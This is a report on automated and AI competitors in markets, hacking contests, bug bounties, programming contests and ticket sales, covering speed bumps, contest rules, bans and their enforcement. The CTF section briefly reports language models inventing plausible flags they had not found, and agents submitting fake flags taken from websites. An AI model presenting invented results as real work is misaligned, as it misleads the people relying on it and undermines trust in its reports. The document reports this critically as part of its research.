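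However, wholesalers benefit from adverse selection on the exchanges. Individuals rarely know what a price will do in the next second, so p is close to zero for a wholesaler that deals only with them. It can offer a slightly better price than the exchange and still make a profit.

Meanwhile, the exchange loses its safest customers to wholesalers. In the earlier example, if wholesalers take 40 of the 90 ordinary trades and snipers still make ten, snipers account for one in six of the trades left on the exchange. The break-even half-spread there rises from 0.5 to 0.83 cents, which makes it easier for wholesalers to offer a better price. The real effect may be weaker, because snipers would probably find fewer quotes to hit on a smaller exchange. Exchanges have started to compete for these customers. Since April 2026, Cboe has let firms on one of its exchanges offer individuals a better price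 in steps of a tenth of a cent.

Institutions do not seem to use private venues mainly for very large trades. Rosenblatt puts dark pools at 17.7% of US volume in 2025, but those specialising in large blocks of shares were among the worst performers. The average off-exchange trade fell to a record low of 156.6 shares in April 2026, according to Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026). Small retail orders lower that average, and so do the programs institutions use to split large orders.

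Dark pools do not always protect their users from sniping. Many pools take their prices from public exchanges, and those prices can be out of date when a trade goes through. Aquilina and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that traders could make about £4.2 million a year from these outdated prices in UK dark pools.

In October 2026, only 27% of UK share trading by value took place on central order books, the public lists of quotes where sniping happens (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA*). This figure is not comparable with the American ones, because the other 73% can include auctions on public venues as well as private deals.

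Investors cannot all leave the order books, because private venues use the prices set there. The FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) describes order books as central to price formation for this reason. If too few people traded on them, private venues would have less reliable prices to copy.

### Slowing an exchange down

A *speed bump* is a short delay that an exchange puts on orders. The best-known one belongs to IEX, the Investors Exchange, which opened as a dark pool in 2013 and became a full US exchange in 2016. Orders travel to its computers through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second).

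IEX's delay protects *pegged* orders, which many of its customers use. The exchange itself adjusts the price of these orders as the best prices elsewhere change, and this process bypasses the coil. When a price moves on another exchange, IEX updates the pegged orders immediately, while a sniper's order has to go through the coil. According to Zhu, IEX chose 350 microseconds because that is roughly the longest time a signal needs to travel from any other exchange to IEX and back. The delay does not protect ordinary fixed-price quotes, because the owner's cancellation also goes through the coil, and delaying both messages equally does not change which arrives first.

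Other exchanges openly delay one side. TSX Alpha, in Toronto, holds incoming orders for a random 1 to 3 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) but exempts quotes above a minimum size. Eurex, in Germany, adds a delay of 1 or 3 milliseconds to orders that trade against existing quotes in some options. Races in London were usually won by 5 to 10 microseconds, so even a one-millisecond delay gives a market maker at least 100 times that margin to cancel a quote.

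A one-sided delay can also protect market makers from ordinary investors. Suppose a fund tries to buy shares on several exchanges at once. Its orders trade immediately on the exchanges without a delay, and market makers on the delayed exchange see those trades and withdraw their quotes before the fund's order gets through. The fund can then buy fewer shares than the screen showed.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has been wary of one-sided delays. It approved IEX's speed bump in 2016 and a similar one at NYSE American, a small exchange, in 2017. In February 2020 it rejected Cboe's proposal for a four-millisecond delay that would not have applied to cancellations. The SEC called the plan discriminatory and said Cboe had not shown it would help the market.

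Nasdaq offers a voluntary alternative, the Midpoint Extended Life Order, or *M-ELO*. Traders who use it accept a short wait and can trade only with others using the same order type, at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. The wait was originally half a second, which matters little to a pension fund but is a very long time for a sniper. Nasdaq cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020 and later made it vary with market conditions. Unlike Lichess, which separates people from labelled bots by account type, Nasdaq admits anyone who accepts the wait. Gonçalves, Kräussl and Levin, whose study Zhu cites, found that the original version made very brief price crashes less common and improved the supply of quotes.

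*Frequent batch auctions*, which Budish and two other economists proposed in 2015, would remove the race more completely. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at one price. In the earlier example, five snipers who want the share at $100.01 would arrive in the same batch. Being first would no longer help, so they would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise towards the new value of $100.05. The market maker would lose little or nothing, and would usually also have time to cancel the old quote before the auction.

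Some venues now hold auctions of roughly this kind. Cboe (2026) reports that trading in its European *periodic auctions* averaged a record €3.8 billion a day in 2025, compared with €12.8 billion for all its European share trading. Aramian and Comerton-Forde note that European periodic auctions differ from the 2015 proposal. The auctions also run alongside continuous trading, so snipers can still race on the ordinary order books.

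### Why the tests disagree

Zhu compared the two American speed bumps, at IEX and NYSE American, which both imposed a delay of 350 microseconds. IEX's appeared to lower trading costs and make prices more efficient across the whole US market, while NYSE American's made no clear difference.

The IEX test relied on the fact that IEX became a full exchange in stages. Other exchanges had to start taking its quotes into account for two shares on 19 August 2016, and the rollout ended on 2 September with all shares whose symbols start with A to U. The first letter of a symbol has little to do with how a share trades, so this resembles a random experiment. Costs fell most for shares that people already traded heavily on IEX, as we would expect if the delay caused the fall.

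The evidence is weaker than the design suggests. IEX had used its delay since 2013 and only its status changed in 2016, so the test cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effect of adding another exchange to the national system. The test covers only about ten trading days before the change and ten after, and IEX handled less than 2% of trading at the time. The unadjusted average cost across the market was 39 basis points before the change and 40 after. It would be surprising if such a small exchange had improved the whole market within two weeks, though other studies of the same event have also found benefits.

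Zhu suggests several reasons why NYSE American's delay had less effect than IEX's. Firms can avoid the delay by renting space beside the exchange's computers. Unlike IEX, the exchange also pays some traders for posting quotes. Its computers are in a different town, so a delay that suited IEX's location may not have suited its own. It moved to a new computer system the day the delay began, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate. It also handled well under 1% of US trading, so it could hardly have changed the wider market.

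Researchers disagree even about the effects of a single speed bump, the delay introduced by TSX Alpha. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that it made trading worse across the Canadian market and increased the profits of fast market makers at the expense of slower ones. Anderson and four colleagues found that its effect was neutral to slightly positive. TSX Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which may have attracted more orders from individuals, so neither result can be attributed to the delay alone.

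There is stronger evidence for Eurex's delay. France's financial regulator found that after the delay began, spreads on French share options narrowed on both Eurex and Euronext, a competing exchange without a delay. For options that traded only on Eurex, the posted spread narrowed but the cost investors paid did not change significantly.

Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that a speed bump usually improves trading on the exchange that adopts it, but that its effect on the whole market is unknown. If snipers avoid the slow exchange and concentrate on the others, spreads will narrow on the slow exchange and widen on the others. A theoretical model by Brolley and Cimon predicts this, although the Eurex results showed the opposite.

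Fast traders can also adapt to delays. Betfair, where people bet against each other on horse races, delays bets too. According to Zhu, Brown and Yang found that the delay protected slower bettors but that faster ones developed ways around it. A test of ten trading days would probably miss this adaptation.

A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, had 56 students in Toronto play as snipers in groups of three. In each of 32 rounds, the first to reach the market won 100 coins, unless a computerised market maker cancelled its quote before any of them arrived. Students had a budget of 10 or 20 coins to spend on speed, and kept whatever they did not spend. The computer took five seconds on average, as did a student who spent nothing.

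The experiment's settings show why an arms race develops. In one version, a student who spent the whole budget on speed took 1.25 seconds on average. If all three students did so, each would win about 31% of rounds. A student who spent nothing while the other two spent everything would win 10%, so speed was worth about 21 coins, more than it cost. But all three would be better off if nobody spent anything, because each would win 25% of rounds and keep the budget.

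Without a speed bump, students spent 75% of their budgets on speed. An equal delay for everyone made no difference, but a delay that applied only to the snipers reduced spending by 20%, to about 60% of the budget. If this one-sided delay lasts two seconds, then in about a third of rounds the market maker cancels before any sniper can arrive, which makes speed less valuable. In the remaining rounds the snipers race each other as before, so speed is still worth about 14 coins. Longer delays reduced spending further.

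Trading firms face the same incentive as the students, although the students were playing for coins over several seconds. A one-sided speed bump can protect market makers quite well and still leave snipers with a strong reason to outspend each other.

### Why no major market banned the machines

Banning machines from a stock market would stop nearly all trading, because pension funds and retail brokers also use programs, whereas a chess organiser can exclude engines because all the other players are people. A ban aimed only at high-frequency firms would remove many of the market makers whose quotes other investors rely on.

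Exchanges also earn a lot from fast traders, whom they charge for trades, space beside the exchange's computers and the quickest data. In 2019 the New York Stock Exchange proposed antennas that would give customers access about two microseconds sooner. Several high-frequency firms objected because they would have had to pay for the service or fall behind firms that did. An exchange that slows everyone down makes such services less valuable and may lose its busiest customers to a competitor. Few exchanges have taken that risk. IEX, which did, had only about 3% of US trading five years after it became an exchange.

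Aquis, a European exchange, came closest to a ban. From February 2016, it let firms that trade with their own money post quotes but not trade against anyone else's, so they could not snipe. A study by Qu, summarised by Aramian and Comerton-Forde, found that spreads on Aquis fell by 11%, the number of shares available at the best European price doubled, and other exchanges were not harmed.

Aquis nevertheless lifted the ban in 2023. It said that without the fast firms' orders there was less trading and customers waited longer for a deal. Its chief executive, Alasdair Haynes, said customers now cared more about trading quickly than about whom they traded with. The ban had reduced sniping as intended, but customers who could easily use other exchanges did not value that enough.

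Regulators have mostly made rules about how trading programs must behave. The European Union's MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, require firms to test their trading algorithms, limit the orders the algorithms can send and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. In the United States, a rule the SEC adopted in 2010 requires brokers to check orders against preset limits before they reach an exchange. These rules reduce the danger from faulty programs, but they don't reduce the advantage that fast, properly working programs have over slower traders.

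Politicians in Europe and the United States have also proposed taxing trades, partly to discourage high-speed trading. Zhu points out that much of high-speed trading consists of placing and cancelling orders, which a tax on completed trades would not apply to.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which helped to measure the London races, sees no current need for further intervention. In July 2026 it said that British share trading remained liquid and efficient even though less of it took place on order books. The FCA plans to watch spreads, trading volumes and the order books' share of trading. It has also asked for views on measures that could require greater use of order books, though it thinks it is unlikely to need them.

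## Hacking contests, bug bounties and programming contests

Stock markets had about twenty years to adapt to automated traders, but organisers of hacking contests had to respond to AI agents within months. In early 2025, agents could match good teams but not the best ones. By spring 2026, they could solve most of the puzzles in a typical online contest, and organisers were trying separate scoreboards, bans and new kinds of puzzle. Companies that pay people to find security flaws and websites that run programming contests have had to deal with similar agents.

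### Ties at the top of the scoreboard

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs and websites to find hidden strings called flags. Most contests use the *Jeopardy* format, in which a team earns points for each flag it submits without having to show how it found the flag. Many players are students who enter mainly to learn, though a good ranking can also help them get a job.

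CyLab, a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, runs picoCTF, an annual student contest that is also open to non-students. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared six years of picoCTF results.

| Year | Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
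| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 the top fifty teams all solved every puzzle, so only their finishing times separated them. Half of the hard puzzles had been solved within five minutes of the start, compared with about 40 minutes in each of the two previous years.

CyLab cannot see which tools players use, so Kearns and colleagues had to infer the cause of the fast solves in 2026. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened. Kearns and colleagues also judged that the hard puzzles were no easier than before, so AI is by far the most likely explanation.

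AI may have helped weaker teams most at first. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 puzzles to human-only teams and to teams with AI. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026), the teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. One human-only team solved all 36, while the best team with AI was much faster but solved 32.

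At a larger Hack The Box contest in 2026, only 54 teams registered an AI agent, but 17 of them finished in the top 25. That may be because strong teams adopt new tools sooner. The count leaves out people who competed from an ordinary account and asked an AI for help.

### Separate scoreboards without prizes

Five contests in 2026 show how differently organisers responded.

| Contest | Rule on AI | Enforcement |
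|---|---|---|
| UMassCTF | Separate division without autonomous agents | Honour system |
| KalmarCTF | Separate scoreboard for teams that declared low AI use | Honour system |
| RITSEC CTF | No solving puzzles with AI | Organisers investigated leading teams |
| BYUCTF | No solving puzzles with AI | Organisers investigated leading teams |
| LakeCTF | No generative AI at all | Trust, with an in-person final |

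The University of Massachusetts contest, UMassCTF (2026), had a separate division called "Old Fashioned". Its players got the same puzzles as everyone else and could ask a chatbot to explain an idea or help debug a script, but they could not hand a whole puzzle to an agent. The organisers had heard from teams that disliked agents but used them to keep up. The organisers considered monitoring software and hidden text to confuse agents, but thought such measures would be invasive and counterproductive.

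UMassCTF's division for people who preferred the older kind of contest offered no prizes, because the organisers expected prizes to tempt people to enter agents secretly. The division did not count towards the world ranking on CTFtime, the site most teams use, but its teams could earn ranking points by submitting the same flags in the regular division.

KalmarCTF had a simpler arrangement, in which teams that made little use of AI could say so and appear on a second scoreboard, also without prizes. In the votes on CTFtime (2026), three of the 22 comments praised this idea and none criticised it. Teams had little reason to lie about their AI use, and no one lost anything if they did.

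Teams also have less reason to enter such a division if it offers no prizes. One interviewee in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) recalled a human-only division that drew little interest because entering it brought no reward. Another, who regards AI as just a tool, said that senior players had told organisers they would not compete unless AI was banned. These are individual impressions, but they point to a difficulty with voluntary separation. Organisers can trust an honour system when little depends on the result, but ambitious players care least about those contests.

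### Bans that organisers policed

RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried banning players from showing a chatbot any part of a puzzle, though they could still ask it to explain a type of attack. Players also had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so that a team submitting many flags in quick succession could not claim to have saved them up.

The organisers wrote several puzzles that would take a skilled person 20 to 30 minutes but an AI almost no time. One hid a simulated computer in the code that sets a web page's appearance. A player had to notice it, work out what kind of computer it was, extract its program and solve the mathematical problem inside. Many teams seemed to do this within ten minutes.

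The organisers did not disqualify anyone for speed alone, but they asked fast teams how they had solved a puzzle. Teams that had done the work explained it enthusiastically and often had opinions about the puzzle. Most of the teams they questioned, however, sent immaculately formatted text and code that an AI had obviously written.

Invented flags were the clearest evidence of AI use. A language model that cannot solve a puzzle often guesses a plausible flag, and a careless user submits it. No person working through the puzzle would arrive at the same string. Most of RITSEC's disqualifications were based on such guesses, so the method mainly caught people who didn't check their AI's output.

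CyLab saw the same carelessness at picoCTF. According to Kearns and colleagues, some players' agents took fake flags from websites that supposedly listed the answers and submitted them. Some of these players then contested their disqualification, saying they had not meant to cheat. Players also asked CyLab to have the misleading sites taken down.

RITSEC disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams. The organisers examined only the leading teams closely, so the number of rule-breakers was probably higher. RITSEC disqualified 28 of the 36 entrants that were then in CTFtime's top 50. An organiser said two of the disqualified teams belonged to the AI companies Anthropic and Z.ai. Someone at Anthropic replied that the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat.

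About twenty teams appealed, and the organisers reversed one decision. As at Chess.com, the people who made the accusations also judged the appeals. Some teams had not read the rules. In others, most members had followed the rules while a few cheated and lied to their teammates.

Players disagreed sharply about the result. Of the 47 ratings with comments on RITSEC's CTFtime page, 27 were 70 or higher, out of a maximum of about 73, and 17 were 3 or lower. Supporters were glad that someone had finally acted, while critics complained of vague rules and arbitrary bans. Some of the low scores were protests against organisers voting for their own event, so the ratings don't reflect only opinions about the ban.

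In *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026), an organiser of BYUCTF, Brigham Young University's contest, describes removing all of the first 21 teams, then seven more before finding two clean ones. The organisers gave up on publishing a top 25 and stopped at ten, by which point they had banned 65 of the 75 highest-placed teams.

That number does not measure AI use. The most common offence the organisers detected was opening a second account to get around the limit on guesses in puzzles that require searching public information, and AI use was often hard to prove. The organisers did not publish the names because only one member had cheated in most of the banned teams. They had banned very few teams in 2025, but the organiser admits they may not have been looking, so closer checking may account for some of the increase.

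In an online discussion, someone asked why hacking contests should be different from the programming contests that ban language models. A contributor, lina@vt.social, replied that an organiser can check a submitted program for signs of AI, whereas a CTF team submits only a flag. RITSEC got around this by demanding explanations, which meant questioning teams one by one.

### A ban that relied on trust

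LakeCTF, a hacking contest run by students and staff at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, banned all generative AI except translation software. The organisers wrote in *The no-LLM policy* that they would not enforce the ban. They reasoned that a determined player could always run a model on a laptop, and that contests already relied on trust to stop teams from sharing flags.

They preferred a complete ban because everyone would understand it. A rule that allowed free models but not paid ones would stop working as free models improved. If players could use chatbots but not agents, they could still paste a short cryptography puzzle into a chat window and get the answer.

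Ten teams totalling 80 players competed in the eight-hour final. Organisers told EPFL (2026) that the players' enthusiasm for the ban had surprised them. Arnav Adepu, a student from the United States, said CTFs had recently become mostly about who had the better AI. The winning team scored 1,843 points, the runners-up 1,829 and the last team 657, so the scores still distinguished between strong teams.

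These were invited finalists speaking to the host university's news service, and people who disliked the ban could have stayed away. But ten teams who can see each other in one room are easier to trust than 800 strangers, and the organisers could include tasks that no chatbot could do for the teams, such as fishing a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with a piece of string.

### Changing the puzzles instead

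OtterSec, a security company that sponsors contests, has committed $100,000 to new formats. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) argues that the problem is how Jeopardy contests award points. A team either has the flag or does not, so once AI can find most flags, the remaining differences between teams come from luck and how much computing each can afford. Writing harder puzzles helps only temporarily, because the next model may solve them.

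Debono would rather score teams on how well they do against each other. In June 2026 he ran a puzzle built around a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the game communicated with its server, then write bots and cheats to beat the other teams' players. Everyone could use AI, but a team could still win by noticing something others had missed. One competitor found a weakness in a rival bot and ambushed it from above.

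This combines a rule change with permission, and it seems to have worked for that puzzle. Debono admits it is unclear how to apply the idea to websites or cryptography, two of the main subjects in these contests. Older formats that score teams against each other also have problems. In *attack and defence* contests, where each team protects its own server while breaking into the others', small teams struggle to compete, and preparation can matter more than finding flaws.

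In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a former leading player argues that organisers who design puzzles to defeat AI tend to produce ones that people find tedious or have to guess at. He also rejects the common comparison of AI with chess engines, because chess players study with engines but may not use them during a game.

### Are people leaving hacking contests?

The same former player writes in *The CTF scene is dead* that the scene is "emptying out". He reports, without giving counts, that his old team and other strong teams have stopped playing, play with fewer people or struggle to reach the top ten, and that some of the best contests, including Plaid CTF, no longer run. He argues that this is because beginners, who used to improve by climbing the scoreboard, now see little progress unless they use AI too.

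According to CyLab, picoCTF drew 39,349 participants in 2019 and 14,286 in 2026, a fall of 64%. However, Kearns and colleagues give no totals for the years between, so the fall may have happened before AI could solve many puzzles. CyLab has kept its puzzles online all year since late 2020, so people who want to practise no longer need to enter the contest. The contest has also become four days shorter.

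CyLab also reported that, among people who competed again in a later year, 84% of those who returned before AI tools were widely available improved their position relative to the field, compared with only 41% of those who returned after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some may have relied on AI instead of building skill. But a player's relative position can fall while their skill rises, if everyone else improves faster. The earlier group also consists only of people who returned in 2022, when picoCTF had added more material for beginners, and an influx of beginners that year could have improved returning players' positions.

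Many players seem fairly relaxed about AI. *CTFs and AI* (2026) reports that when the organisers of Ph0wn, a contest in France, asked players for feedback, about 80% had no objection to AI. About 30% just wanted to win, another 30% wanted to learn from a few puzzles with or without AI, and 20% enjoyed the different skills it required. Only about 10% said that AI spoiled the fun when it solved a puzzle easily. However, the post does not give the number of responses, and people who had already quit would not have filled in the form.

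Puzzle writers were more discouraged than players. They may spend weeks on a puzzle that an agent solves in seconds, and LakeCTF's organisers also mention writers losing motivation. Contests depend on volunteers to write the puzzles, so losing these writers could do more damage than losing a much larger number of players. The number of entrants would not reflect the loss of writers until contests started to disappear.

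### XBOW and the HackerOne ranking

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a security flaw. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, ranks researchers by reputation points based on the number and seriousness of the flaws they report. In February 2025 it began admitting AI agents, which it calls "hackbots", under special rules, including that a person must check an agent's findings before submitting them.

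By June, an agent from the start-up XBOW led the US ranking. According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, the company had trained it on CTF puzzles, which suit machine learning because an agent either finds the flag or does not. XBOW then built tools to select the HackerOne targets with the best return. Its staff chose what to attack and sometimes supplied login details. The agent then looked for flaws by itself, and people checked the results.

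Critics thought it unfair to rank XBOW against individuals, because it had investors, a team of engineers and an agent that could work day and night. They also questioned the quality of its finds. HackerOne scores the impact of each flaw from 1 to 50, and XBOW's score was around 17, typical of someone who reports many minor or moderate flaws. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, disputed this criticism and promised to publish more complex examples.

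In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne co-founder Prins announced that the company would divide its ranking. HackerOne did so soon afterwards, and its *Hacking in the Age of AI* described the change as a distinction between individual researchers and "AI-powered collectives". Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW differed from individual hackers because it was a company, not because it used AI, since many of them use AI too. The new ranking therefore protects individuals from competing with organisations, but not with other individuals who use powerful agents.

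In August 2025, Waisman (2025) reported in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW's agent had come first in the worldwide ranking for the second quarter. He said this had answered the company's question of whether an AI could match human hackers, and that XBOW would now focus on testing customers' software before release, while still using HackerOne for experiments.

Money probably mattered as well. De Moor had told CyberScoop that the agent had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run. XBOW could justify that loss while the ranking brought it publicity, much as makers of chess computers once entered tournaments to get ratings for their advertisements. Once the ranking was well known, XBOW gained less from staying at the top.

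HackerOne separated the rankings, but people and agents still compete for the same bounties because programmes usually pay only the first to report a flaw. Prins said that some researchers make their living from large numbers of small flaws, the kind of work agents do best. He advised companies to make sure their payments reflected what mattered most to them as agents got better at finding less serious flaws.

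Suppose a researcher reports 20 minor flaws a month at $200 each and earns $4,000. If agents report five of them first and companies cut the reward to $150, the researcher earns $2,250, a fall of 44%. Someone who finds one serious flaw a month might lose nothing.

In mid-2025, experienced researchers were not rushing to find other work. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, expected more competition to find simple flaws but thought new software would keep introducing other flaws. HackerOne said individuals still found most of the serious flaws. These assessments came before the models that swept picoCTF in 2026, and neither of HackerOne's posts includes human researchers' earnings or the number who were active. HackerOne could settle the question by publishing payments to individuals before and after February 2025, broken down by the severity of the flaw.

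### Codeforces' rule against AI help

Codeforces is the largest website for competitive programming. In a typical round, contestants have about two hours to write programs that solve about five problems. The site runs each program on hidden tests, then adjusts the contestants' ratings using a system similar to the one in chess. People compete from home, and employers notice high ratings.

The programming contest site Codeforces announced explicit rules on AI on 14 September 2024. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, examined the rules of several such sites and interviewed people who run them. During a contest, the sites generally treat pasting a problem into a language model or submitting code that a model wrote as plagiarism. They usually allow contestants to translate a problem or use very light autocompletion. One site bans AI in its lower divisions and allows limited use for routine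 tasks in the top ones.

Rules limiting AI use are hard to enforce because older detection methods compare programs to find copying. Copied programs resemble each other even after some editing, but a language model can write the same solution in many styles, so the comparison finds nothing. One coordinator of beginners' rounds had seen people rely on AI in thirty contests without triggering an automatic check.

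Moderators therefore look for other signs, such as long comments, needlessly elaborate code or contestants solving the hardest problem but skipping the easy ones. A moderator at the Chinese site Luogu said that his team could catch 200 AI cheats in an evening, but that they would return the next week with new accounts. Other cheats buy answers in encrypted chat groups and have a model rewrite them. Moderators once leaked a deliberately flawed solution into these groups, and hundreds of submissions then failed in the same way.

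Pan and colleagues tested the effect of the September 2024 announcement with records from 336 Codeforces contests between 2022 and 2025. The site removed participants for invalid submissions at rates of about 2–3% in its two lowest divisions, 1.8% in the second division and 0.18% in the first. These rates did not jump after the announcement, and in two divisions they fell slightly.

A stable rate could mean that the rule deterred people or that the site failed to catch them. To investigate, the researchers looked for signs of automation. One measure was how regularly someone solved problems:

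CV = standard deviation of the times between solves / average time between solves

A contestant who solves problems at perfectly regular intervals has a coefficient of variation (CV) of zero. After the announcement, many more contestants in several divisions had a CV below 0.2. More of the successful programs were also in Python, which Pan and colleagues suggest may point to AI-generated code.

Neither sign is strong evidence of AI use. The analysis includes people with as few as three solves, and someone whose three solves were 10 and 12 minutes apart would have a CV below 0.2. The number of such people could also have grown because more people took part, and Python is popular for other reasons. Still, the signs make it hard to believe that the rule stopped most AI use.

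The researchers also surveyed 207 contestants, of whom 89% considered AI use during a contest to be cheating and 88% said they would follow the organisers' rules. Only 61% trusted organisers to enforce them fairly. The survey probably reached people who care about contests more than most, and cheaters had little reason to answer honestly. Still, the results suggest that Codeforces' main difficulty is enforcing its rule, since most regular contestants already agree with it.

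In the 37 interviews, almost everyone accepted using AI to translate a problem, and everyone condemned asking a model to check a program before submitting it. They disagreed about having AI write standard pieces of code. Most would allow it only before the contest starts, when players have always been free to prepare.

### What problem setters can do

Problem setters now often test a new problem on a language model before using it. Some reject an easy problem if the model solves it at once, and have started writing easy problems that need a short chain of reasoning instead of just a standard technique. Other setters think stopping cheats is the site's job. Problems that a beginner can solve but a strong model cannot are getting harder to write, so this approach probably won't work for much longer in the lower divisions.

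One setter tests hard problems too, because if cheats solve a very hard problem early, honest contestants may see this on the live scoreboard, assume the problem is easy and waste time on it. Organisers of a final in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) worried about this when a company entered an AI model as a team. For two hours, they allowed it to attempt only problems that a human team had already solved. The model solved one of the 13 problems and came near the bottom, but the technology soon improved. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that a model had scored well enough for sixth place at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students.

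In July 2025, the Japanese programming site AtCoder let an OpenAI model compete openly against leading human programmers in the optimisation division of its World Tour Finals in Tokyo. Competitors had ten hours to write a program for a problem with no perfect answer, and better solutions earned higher scores, as Debono recommends for hacking contests. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, won, and the model came second. The format still separated the competitors, but models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of who would win today.

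### Practising with AI for contests without it

In-person finals make cheating much harder. At the ICPC and the school olympiad, staff search contestants on entry, and the computers have no internet connection. These contests can also show whether people who practise with AI learn anything from it.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and identified those who later took part in either event. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI help would produce: more practice problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts overall and fewer quick corrections.

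After ChatGPT's release, users who never reached the in-person contests gained about 18 fewer rating points for each standard deviation increase in how closely their practice fitted this pattern. That is about 6% of their average gain, and small compared with the roughly 200 points between many of the site's ranks. Yao found no clear effect among users who reached those contests. Among ICPC contestants who had started on Codeforces in the AI era, those whose practice shifted further towards the pattern tended to be in higher-scoring teams.

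Yao's explanation is that people can use AI to replace practice or to support it. People who have a model write the answer learn little, while those who ask it for hints and explanations may learn faster. Qualifying rounds that ban AI let through mainly people who use it to support practice. As a precedent, Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

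A simpler explanation for the ICPC result is that people who become better programmers solve more problems at the first attempt, with or without AI, and also score higher. Yao partly addresses this by showing that the link was stronger among people who started in the AI era than among those who started earlier. But the two groups may also differ in other ways, and ICPC scores are for teams of three, so they are an imprecise measure of what any one member had learned.

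## AI agents in ticket sales, online shopping, prediction markets and debate

Software also competes with people, or acts for them, outside organized contests. Brokers use it to buy concert tickets before fans can, shoppers send AI agents to online stores, traders run it on prediction markets, and researchers have used it to argue with strangers on Reddit. Ticket sellers, stores and moderators have mostly tried to keep it out, but they often struggle, partly because a real person is usually behind the account.

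### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

When tickets for a popular concert go on sale, a bot can send its request and fill in the forms within a fraction of a second, while a fan is still choosing seats. Sellers limit how many tickets each customer may buy, but a broker can get around the limit by opening hundreds of accounts and running the bot from all of them at once.

In 2022, billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed Ticketmaster's website when it sold tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, according to ChannelNews' *FTC Targets Ticket Scalper Who Made $1.8m From Taylor Swift Sales*. The company cancelled its sale to the general public. Swift said 2.4 million people got tickets. Demand was so high that many fans would have missed out even without bots.

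The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans bypassing the security measures that sellers use to enforce purchase limits. It also bans selling tickets obtained that way, as Music Business Worldwide's *Trump targets scalpers* explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has seldom enforced the law. When the FTC sued the Maryland broker Key Investment Group in August 2025, the National Consumers League said it was only the second time the law had been enforced in nearly a decade.

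The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert where the limit was six per customer, according to Claims Journal (2025). That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so every account could have stayed within the limit even though the total was 45 times what one customer was allowed. ChannelNews reports that the company earned over $1.8 million by reselling 2,280 Swift tickets, or about $790 per ticket.

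Sellers try to catch duplicate accounts by checking internet addresses and phone numbers. The FTC says the ticket reseller Key Investment Group disguised its internet addresses and used SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards, to receive verification codes (PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*).

Key Investment Group denies using bots. It had sued the FTC a month before the FTC sued it, arguing that the agency was equating the routine use of several accounts with running ticket-buying software, according to TicketNews (2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case, reasoning that the law covers more than bots (Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*). The judge also let a constitutional challenge to the case continue, and in May the FTC asked him to reconsider that decision.

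If the FTC's interpretation stands, the law will also cover brokers who pay people to buy tickets manually. The law would then be much harder to evade than a ban on automated buying, because the FTC would not have to prove what kind of software, if any, made each purchase.

Ticket sellers have mixed incentives, like poker sites that earn fees from bots. According to the FTC's complaint, as reported by PYMNTS, Ticketmaster noticed in 2018 that brokers were using thousands of accounts, but warned internally that stricter enforcement could have a "serious negative economic impact". Ticketmaster also runs a resale platform, so it can earn money twice from the same ticket. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), they allege that the companies helped brokers get around ticket limits and misled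 the public about enforcing them.

### Lotteries and named tickets

A seller can remove the advantage of speed by holding a lottery. Suppose 50,000 fans and a broker with 2,000 accounts compete for 5,000 purchases. If the seller serves buyers in order of arrival, the broker's bots could make 2,000 of the purchases, or 40%. In a lottery, the broker would hold 2,000 of the 52,000 entries and win about 192 purchases, or 4%.

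The broker's best response is to open more accounts. With 20,000 accounts, it would win about 1,430 purchases, so a lottery works well only if the seller can also stop people from entering repeatedly. Some sellers require a verified phone number or a payment card for each entry. A broker can buy more of both, but each extra entry then costs money.

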